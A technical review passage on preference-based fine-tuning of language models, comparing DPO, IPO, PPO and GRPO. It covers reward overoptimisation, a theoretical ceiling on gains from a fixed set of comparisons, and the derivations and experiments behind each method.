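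Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or made it collapse, so Wang and colleagues drew their reinforcement learning prompts from the reward model's preference dataset. They also removed mathematics prompts, which had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. With the smallest reward model and a small KL penalty, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained stably for 350 steps. Changing how the loss was averaged and limiting extreme rewards extended this to 950 steps. The largest reward model needed none of these measures.

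A better score on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a better training signal. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used their verdicts to train policies. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges larger than the policy brought further gains. But in one comparison, a judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%.

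Other researchers change what information the reward model can use. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, for example, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep length and flattery from affecting the score.

### The ceiling set by the number of comparisons

These remedies are meant to make better use of a fixed set of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated how much any method could gain from such a set.

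Their mathematical model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which the researchers choose without knowing anything about the rewards. The reference model also knows nothing about quality, so its average reward is μ. A new policy may use all the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the reference model may not exceed K on average. Its average gain over μ is then at most

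σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two parts, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

**The KL budget.** For any function f of the chosen response, the policy's average of f is at most the KL divergence plus log E(e^f), where E is the average under the reference model. Let f be t times the response's reward above μ, for some positive number t. Since rewards are normally distributed and the reference model ignores them, log E(e^f) is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that

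gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The result matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, which rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of every other response is still μ. The policy therefore cannot do better than if it were given the exact reward of every compared response and chose the best suitable one. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and a similar calculation bounds the policy's average gain over μ by σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

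The ceiling rises slowly with more data because it depends on the number of comparisons only through a logarithm. Suppose half of all responses suit a given prompt and the KL budget is large enough that data is the limit. With 10,000 comparisons the ceiling is 4.29σ, and with 100,000 it is 4.80σ, about 12% higher. If only one response in a hundred is suitable, the ceiling starts at 3.26σ and the same increase in data raises it by about 20%. In both cases, a KL budget beyond log(1 + 2pM) does not raise the ceiling, so ten times as much data increases the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units.

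Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of pairs and proxy can achieve a gain that grows at the same rate, even with noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The test of the predicted growth used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. Adding prompts increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The result recorded for each proxy was the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

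For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Replacing √(log M) with √M explained 80.3%, and with M itself 57.1%. This is strong evidence that gains slow down sharply as M grows, but the evidence for the square root is weaker, since log M alone explained 99.0%. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. The gains grew in much the same way with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

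The experiment used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, but no reinforcement learning. Annotators had not compared any responses to the 128 test prompts, so each proxy had to generalise from other prompts. The theory represents this ability only through p, and assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar responses outside the dataset. A reward model that generalises well could therefore exceed the theoretical ceiling.

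In the theory, the ceiling holds for any policy built from the comparisons, with or without a reward model. The proof does not depend on how the policy uses the data, so it applies to both DPO and PPO. Dropping the reward model cannot raise the ceiling, because doing so adds no information about which responses are good.

The ceiling on expected quality levels off rather than falls as the KL budget grows. If the proxy scored each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, a policy's average proxy reward would equal its average gold reward, and optimising harder could never reduce expected quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from the ways a particular proxy differs from those expected rewards. A direct preference method could decline less than PPO or more, depending on the errors in its implicit reward.

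## The DPO paper: no separate reward model, and a first test on new inputs

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO maximises. Their derivation shows that the policy itself defines an implicit reward, so DPO trains without a separate reward network. If a direct preference method declines less than PPO, the reason must be the errors in its implicit reward or the way training uses that reward.

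### The derivation

For a given prompt x and reward r, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is, as explained earlier, a reweighted version of the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

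Substituting this expression into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The same expression lets a policy stand in for a reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy being trained in the place of π* and minimises

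−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the reward model's logistic loss, with the implicit reward where the network's score used to be.

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.2 and response B 0.8, and annotators prefer A by 4 to 1. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy gives each response a probability of 0.5. The implicit rewards are then log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 for A and log(0.5/0.8) ≈ −0.47 for B, a gap of log 4. A has the higher implicit reward even though the two responses are equally likely, because the reward measures how much each response's probability has changed from the reference model.

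Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The preferred response's own probability can still fall, as long as the rejected one's falls proportionally more. The update is scaled by the factor σ(−m) from Im and Li's analysis, where m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and drops to about 0.05 once m reaches 3. When Rafailov and colleagues trained on summaries without this weighting, the policy degenerated into repeating the word "when".

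### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and not on the response, predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such an amount can turn any reward into exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. Writing the reward in this form therefore does not limit which preferences DPO can learn.

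The result also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. Under that assumption, fitting a reward to the comparisons and then fully optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as minimising the DPO loss, as long as the comparisons determine the reward. If they don't determine a response's score, the two methods can produce different rewards that fit the comparisons equally well.

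Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so they may be unable to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if some setting of the policy's parameters expresses the true reward, DPO with unlimited data still finds the RLHF policy. If none does, DPO finds the closest implicit reward that the policy can express, giving the most weight to the pairs that annotators compared most often.

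Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start, θ = 0, so all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to favour A over C, which also makes B, the best response, less likely. At β = 1, θ ends near 1, B's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to about 1.85. With enough data, an explicit reward model with a separate score for each response would learn all three rewards, and RLHF would then lower θ. Label noise doesn't cause this failure, since the example assumes unlimited comparisons.

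DPO thus moves the reward into the policy's probabilities and does not remove it.

### Why DPO might still overfit less

PPO can search throughout training for responses that a frozen reward model overrates. DPO does not search this way, because its implicit reward changes with the policy and each update uses two responses that an annotator compared.

Unlike offline DPO, PPO also relies on a reward model to score increasingly unfamiliar text. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a proxy reward model agreed with a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters on such text. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token (a word or part of one) that was extremely unlikely given the text of the proxy's training data. They paired responses from PPO training with the initial model's responses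 to the same prompts. In three runs, the two reward models agreed on 72–76% of pairs with supported responses, but only 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

Another argument for DPO is that it trains more stably. In the RLHF objective, β log Z(x) acts as a baseline for judging whether a response is better than expected. Omitting it doesn't change the best policy, but can make PPO's updates very noisy. PPO therefore usually trains another network to estimate a baseline, and that network can be hard to train. In DPO the term cancels, so DPO doesn't need to estimate a baseline. This is a good reason to expect fewer failed training runs, but a stable method can still overfit noisy labels.

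One experiment by Rafailov and colleagues distinguishes better optimisation from less overfitting. A language model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO earned the highest true reward at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. That version had no reward model error to exploit, so DPO's lead over it must have come from more effective optimisation.

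### What the paper claimed, and what it left open

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, is simpler and more stable, and performs at least as well with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They did not claim that it prevents overoptimisation. In their discussion section, they asked what form overoptimisation takes in DPO, and whether a slight fall in their dialogue model's win rate late in training was an example of it. They also left open how DPO generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model.

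Later experiments have found much clearer declines. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped significantly. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO did worse on the gold reward when it was trained for longer, on the full dataset rather than 100,000 examples. Overfitting to the training prompts may explain the second result, but the researchers did not test this.

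Dai and colleagues accept that DPO can deteriorate, but they call this overfitting rather than reward overoptimisation. In their view, reward overoptimisation occurs when a reward model scores unfamiliar responses from the policy too highly. DPO uses no separate reward model, so it cannot have this problem, though it can overfit its training set and then do worse on new prompts. The disagreement is partly about definitions. DPO avoids overoptimisation automatically if the term refers only to this cause, but only experiments can show whether it avoids the broader problem of quality falling while the training objective improves.

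Dai and colleagues' results give limited support to the favourable view of DPO. DPO's responses won 65.9% of comparisons with the initial 7-billion-parameter model and 62.3% with a standard PPO policy. But the PPO policy was trained without a KL penalty, and they attribute its poor results to severe overoptimisation. DPO's loss has the penalty built in, so the comparison favoured DPO. DPO won only 26.3% of comparisons with their own method, which keeps the reward model and PPO but assigns a very low value to unsupported tokens. In this experiment, keeping the policy away from text that the reward model cannot score reliably therefore worked better than doing without a reward model.

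### From Reddit posts to news articles

Rafailov and colleagues also ran a first test on unfamiliar inputs. They had trained DPO and PPO policies to summarise Reddit posts, starting both from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They gave both policies news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset. Sampling temperature controls how random the output is, and at 0 the policy always picks the most likely next token.

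| Test | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | about 0.61 | 0.57 |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

DPO kept its lead over PPO on news articles, and at temperature 0 the lead grew from about 4 points to 10, even though PPO also used extra unlabelled Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues fairly describe the result as initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO.

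The result is weak evidence that DPO overfits less. Both win rates fell sharply, but the summaries used for comparison also changed, so the fall does not measure how much worse the policies became. The comparison includes no result for the fine-tuned model on news, so it cannot show whether preference training helped or harmed the model there. Rafailov and colleagues give no error bars, and they checked GPT-4's judgments against human judgments only on Reddit posts.

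PPO could also have lost on both datasets because it was poorly tuned, even if its reward model had not overfitted. In their dialogue experiment, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model. That does not prove that the summarisation baseline was weak, but one PPO policy cannot represent the method in general. Even a perfectly tuned baseline would not isolate the effect of the reward model, because PPO and DPO also differ in where their training responses come from.

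*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and included the missing baseline. It also tested GRPO, an online method that uses a reward model to score several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's win rates on news articles, judged by GPT-5-nano. All the preference labels came from Reddit.

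| Data for supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning only | Then DPO | Then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.1% | 38.3% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news | 57.3% | 68.5% | 60.7% |

After fine-tuning on Reddit alone, DPO barely improved on the fine-tuned model, and GRPO was 20 points ahead of DPO. When the fine-tuning data included news, DPO led GRPO by 8 points and PPO, which scored 58.1%, by 10. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on the data used for fine-tuning before preference training, so the original 10-point lead may not be a general property of DPO.

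The highest win rate, 83.4%, came from supervised fine-tuning on news summaries written by a larger model, with no preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found that such synthetic data made the outputs much less varied.

### Comparisons across many tasks

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison. They trained TÜLU 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. Both methods used the same labels and prompts, with at most about 61,000 comparisons per dataset. The researchers then used eleven benchmarks to test skills such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, most of which the preference datasets did not specifically target. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

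| Preference dataset | Overall | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Average | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets. Its average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant but small, and the results varied widely between skills. PPO's apparent advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic responses. When trained on those labels, DPO's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO's fell only to 79.4. PPO, which uses an explicit reward model, therefore learned less of an undesirable preference from this dataset, contrary to what the favourable view of DPO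 would suggest. On truthfulness, DPO did better with four of the five datasets.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, and the models' overall scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

They also found signs of the weakness that DPO's supporters point to. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results in mathematics when PPO used prompts from other sources, even if those prompts were mathematical. In a later run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, adding mathematics and coding prompts cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The overall score fell to 58.9, below the policy's 61.3 before preference training. The same change lowered the TÜLU 2 policy's overall score by only 0.4 points.

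Offline DPO cannot fail in this way, because it trains only on prompts with labelled responses. For the same reason, it cannot benefit from unlabelled prompts as PPO sometimes did. PPO raised TÜLU 2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46% to 62% when it used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set.

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and DPO on Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token, much as a language model generates text. Both methods used a reward model. GRPO used it to score new images throughout training. DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, each containing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several images the model had generated beforehand. The training prompts were long and detailed, while the out-of-domain test used short prompts beginning "a photo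 of".

DPO did better than GRPO on the familiar kind of prompt with all five reward models tested. On the short prompts, which were unfamiliar, GRPO did better with all four reward models tested and always scored above the untrained model's 78.0. DPO fell below 78.0 with two of the four, scoring 77.3 and 77.7. These differences are small and come from a different medium, but both methods learnt from the same reward models, so the absence of a reward model cannot explain why DPO gained more than GRPO on familiar prompts and less on unfamiliar ones.

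## The IPO paper: a missing reward model as missing regularisation

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO's lack of a separate reward model as an advantage. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it also removes a safeguard. In practice, reward models underfit their labels, which keeps the policy near the reference model, and DPO loses this protection. The paper proposes another direct preference method, identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss limits how far each comparison can move the policy.

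### How one-sided labels cancel the KL penalty

If annotators always prefer response A to response B, the reward gap between them grows without limit, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), so it never produces B, however large β is, even if the reference model almost always did.

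Few preferences are that certain, but small samples often make them look so. Suppose annotators prefer A with probability 0.8. A wins all of three comparisons with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, and all of ten with probability about 0.11. A pair with a single label always looks certain, and here that label favours B with probability 0.2. When it does, the policy that exactly minimises the DPO loss gives zero probability to A, the response most annotators prefer.

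In mathematics the certainty can be real, because a correct answer should always be preferred to an incorrect one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that DPO may be a poor fit for such data. Correct and incorrect solutions often share much of their text, so driving the incorrect one's probability to zero can harm the model's overall performance.

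### Why an underfitted reward model helps

RLHF trains the policy on the reward model's scores, not directly on the labels. Suppose a developer stops training the reward model when it scores A above B by 2. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e², about 7.4. At β = 10, it multiplies them by only 1.2. Because the reward gap is finite, the KL penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

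"Underfitting" here means not reaching the exact minimum of the training loss. A reward model that underfits in this sense can still overfit in the ordinary sense, as Zhu and colleagues' models did.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues cite early RLHF research in which regularising the reward model was important to support their claim. The developers of InstructGPT and those at Anthropic trained their reward models for a single pass over the data, which also fits the claim. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues offer the claim as an observation, and none of their experiments trains a reward model.

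### Deriving the IPO loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues begin with a family of objectives,

E(Ψ(P(y beats y′))) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the policy writes y, the response y′ comes from the distribution that supplied the preference dataset, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Let Ψ be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y′), and the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO.

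Log-odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. They also have no upper limit, so the log-odds of a response that always wins can outweigh any KL penalty.

IPO uses the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p. A response's win rate w(y), its average chance of beating a response from the dataset's distribution, then takes the place of the reward. Write h for the log-ratio gap between two responses:

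h = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)).

Under the best policy, h = (w(y) − w(y′))/β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1/β.

Developers have labels rather than win rates. Let I be 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the average of (h − I/β)² gives the same policy as fitting the true difference in win rates, if y and y′ are independent draws from the same distribution. The proof works because h is a difference between two terms, one for each response, so only the average label for each response affects the result, and that average is its win rate.

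Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the error is (h − 1/β)². With the rejected response first, the gap becomes −h and the label is 0, so the error is h². The average of the two is

(h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term does not depend on the policy, so the IPO loss on one comparison is

(log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))².

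DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. In terms of implicit reward, the target gap is ½ whatever the value of β.

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and A wins every comparison. IPO then gives A a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO gives A a probability of 1 at every β. A sample of three labels produces this case if A wins all three. The table compares it with what each method would learn from unlimited labels if the true preference for A were 0.8.

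| Probability of A | DPO, unlimited labels | DPO, three wins for A | IPO, unlimited labels | IPO, three wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

At β = 1, the small sample changes IPO's result much less than DPO's. At β = 0.1, DPO would almost exclude B even with perfect data, so sampling error hardly matters for this pair. The same β also imposes a stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO, and IPO needs a β of about 0.22 to match DPO's 0.80 at β = 1. Part of IPO's apparent advantage at equal β therefore comes from the stronger penalty rather than from better design.

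IPO does not correct a wrong label. If the only comparison happens to favour B, IPO at β = 1 gives B a probability of 0.62.

### Experiments with up to a thousand responses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the methods on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a fixed list of responses, each with its own adjustable score. One problem had three responses and a single comparison of each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

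After training, DPO always chose A at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. With a uniform reference model, the exact minimum of the IPO loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

The methods were also tested on a larger problem with 1,000 responses. The simulated annotators had no preference among them, so each label was a coin flip and the best policy was the uniform reference model. The dataset held 1,000 comparisons, so each response appeared about twice on average. By chance, about 230 responses would win every comparison they appeared in, and about 230 would lose every one.

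DPO concentrated probability on a few of the winners and pushed the losers' probabilities as low as e^(−57). Raising β had little effect. IPO also fitted the noise when β was small, but it came close to the uniform policy when β was large. In a version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the dataset grew, and IPO needed far fewer comparisons than DPO.

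These results are good evidence that DPO can overfit in the strict sense, since the labels in the larger problem were purely random. They give little indication of how often this happens in a language model.

### What else can keep the gap finite

The argument concerns the exact minimum of the DPO loss, which no finite training run reaches when it lies at infinity. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, accept the argument but note that β can still limit how fast training approaches the minimum. In the example with two equally likely responses, ordinary gradient descent with small steps takes about a thousand times as long to reach odds of 99 to 1 at β = 3 as at β = 1, so a developer who stops early still benefits from the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues agree that early stopping can curb DPO's overfitting. Their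 own experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales small gradients into larger steps and so reduces the slowdown from a higher β.

An explicit reward model would fail in the same way if its developers trained it to convergence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, even if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If nothing else restrains the scores, one-sided labels leave no finite minimum, and a policy fully optimised against the fully trained reward model would also stop producing B. A separate reward model protects against this failure only if its developers limit its training.

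Stopping DPO early still differs from stopping a reward model early. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO is no longer strictly equivalent to RLHF once training includes constraints such as early stopping or weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. An RLHF developer can choose how closely the reward model fits the labels and, separately, how far the policy may move, whereas a single DPO training run determines both. The underfitting argument is more defensible when it rests on this loss of separate control than when it rests on the claim about infinite rewards.

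The bandit experiments also leave out generalisation, because each response had its own score and only comparisons could link the scores. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so opposite labels on similar pairs can keep a gap finite. Fisch and colleagues reply that policies can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of comparisons, so the bandit case may be closer to practice than it looks. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that IPO overoptimises there too.

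### The costs of a fixed target

IPO avoids infinite gaps by giving every comparison the same finite target, which may be too small to change which response the policy is more likely to write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the condition under which the target is large enough. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. At β = 1, meeting IPO's target multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e^0.5, about 1.65, so the policy is still about 12 times as likely to write the rejected response. Meeting the target reverses the ranking only if β is below about 0.17.

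A fixed target can also make additional evidence for a preference weaken the learned preference. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C, and the reference model gives all three responses the same probability. At β = 1, IPO fits a log-ratio gap of 0.5 between each neighbouring pair, so the gap between A and C is 1. If an annotator then directly prefers A to C, that comparison also has a target of 0.5, and minimising the total loss reduces the gap between A and C to 0.67. Fisch and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in longer rankings.

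Hu and colleagues object that DPO and IPO use the same β for every prompt, whether or not the reference model already answers it well. Their ideal policy gives responses in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A 80% of the time and the reference model already gives A with probability 0.8, which matches this ideal. At β = 1, DPO raises the probability to 0.94 and IPO raises it to 0.84. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any loss of this kind that improves the policy where the reference model is poor must also worsen it where the reference model is already ideal. A developer who wants the majority's favourite every time would not count the rise from 0.8 to 0.94 as damage.

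In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) question whether IPO restores the KL penalty. The IPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, so it stays the same if both probabilities fall by the same factor. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only when the comparisons can include every response that the reference model might generate. For language models, a finite dataset almost never meets that condition, so many policies can minimise the loss.

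### Finite targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues replace IPO's fixed target with one that depends on the pair. They train an explicit reward model r on the comparisons, and then train the policy to minimise

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · h)²,

where h is the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. They call this reward model distillation. If the reward model puts two responses 1.39 apart, the policy's implicit rewards should also be 1.39 apart, and a close pair might have a target of only 0.2. IPO corresponds to a target of ½ for every labelled pair. Training stays offline, because the reward model scores a fixed set of responses in advance.

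Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with deliberately skewed labels. A gold reward model, trained on human comparisons, relabelled the data and later scored the policies. In the relabelled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time when the lengths differed noticeably. They then selected training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. A policy trained on the 20% set could therefore learn a misleading preference for short summaries.

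When longer summaries won at most half the comparisons, the distilled policies significantly outscored both DPO and IPO. The best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. The policy matched whichever reward model it already fitted best, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. When longer summaries won more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best, again significantly outscoring DPO and IPO.

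This is the closest test of the claim that a reward model acts as a regulariser. Single-model distillation used the same labels as DPO and no new responses, so extra data cannot explain its advantage. IPO also minimises a squared error, so the form of the loss alone cannot explain it either. The reward models trained for 3,000 steps of 64 comparisons, or more than six passes over a full training set, so the benefit did not depend on stopping after one pass.

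The ensemble method is harder to apply elsewhere because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the misleading feature and built the subsets around it. A developer may not know what has skewed the labels. An ensemble of versions saved during one reward model's training brought no gain.

With unskewed labels, the reward model hardly helped. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the policy distilled from a single reward model won 65.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, against 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly, the two each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The ensemble did only slightly better, winning 49.7% of its comparisons with DPO and losing 46.9%.

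### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Finite targets do not help if no set of rewards can express the annotators' preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from errors due to the limits of the model and the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both reward gaps are log 4, so the gap between A and C is log 16 and people should prefer A to C 94% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no rewards fit all three comparisons, even though the ranking is consistent.

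Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch with what they call the triangle-curl. For three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. Under the Bradley–Terry model the sum is zero, because each response's reward is added once and subtracted once. In the example, the sum is log 4 + log 4 − log 4, or 1.39. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples, and it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

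They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

(error from the model's limited capacity) + triangle-curl / 24.

A larger network can make the capacity term as small as desired but doesn't change the triangle-curl. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. In the three-response example with random pairs, the triangle-curl is 0.43, which limits the excess to at most about 0.018. The actual excess is about 0.012. The best fit predicts that people prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 87% of the time, but both are actually 80%.

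An explicit Bradley–Terry reward model has the same problem because it also predicts preferences from score differences, so adding or removing one does not affect this error. Gopalan and colleagues studied the capacity term in cases where preferences do follow the Bradley–Terry model but the policy cannot express the rewards. IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model, since win rates exist for any pattern of preferences, but it optimises for a high average win rate rather than for reproducing each preference.

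With finite data, the bound gains a term for estimation error, which a larger network may increase. This version of the result requires every score to stay within a fixed range. Ordinary DPO has no such limit, so the guarantee does not cover the unlimited gaps that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe. Wills and colleagues also exclude completely certain preferences, and they leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work.

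## Responses that no annotator compared

The IPO and DPO losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, so neither loss directly limits the probability of any other response. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a ratio of 4 to 1, and so do 0.004 and 0.001, but the second pair leaves 99.5% of the probability for responses that no annotator compared. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as having two probabilities to learn with only one constraint on them.

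### One comparison and three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which A beat B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability and never writes C. If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β).

It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, so 90% of the probability can go to C.

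| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RLHF cannot produce the policy in the middle row, because its best policy only reweights the reference probabilities. C has zero probability under the reference policy, so it stays at zero whatever score the reward model gives it.

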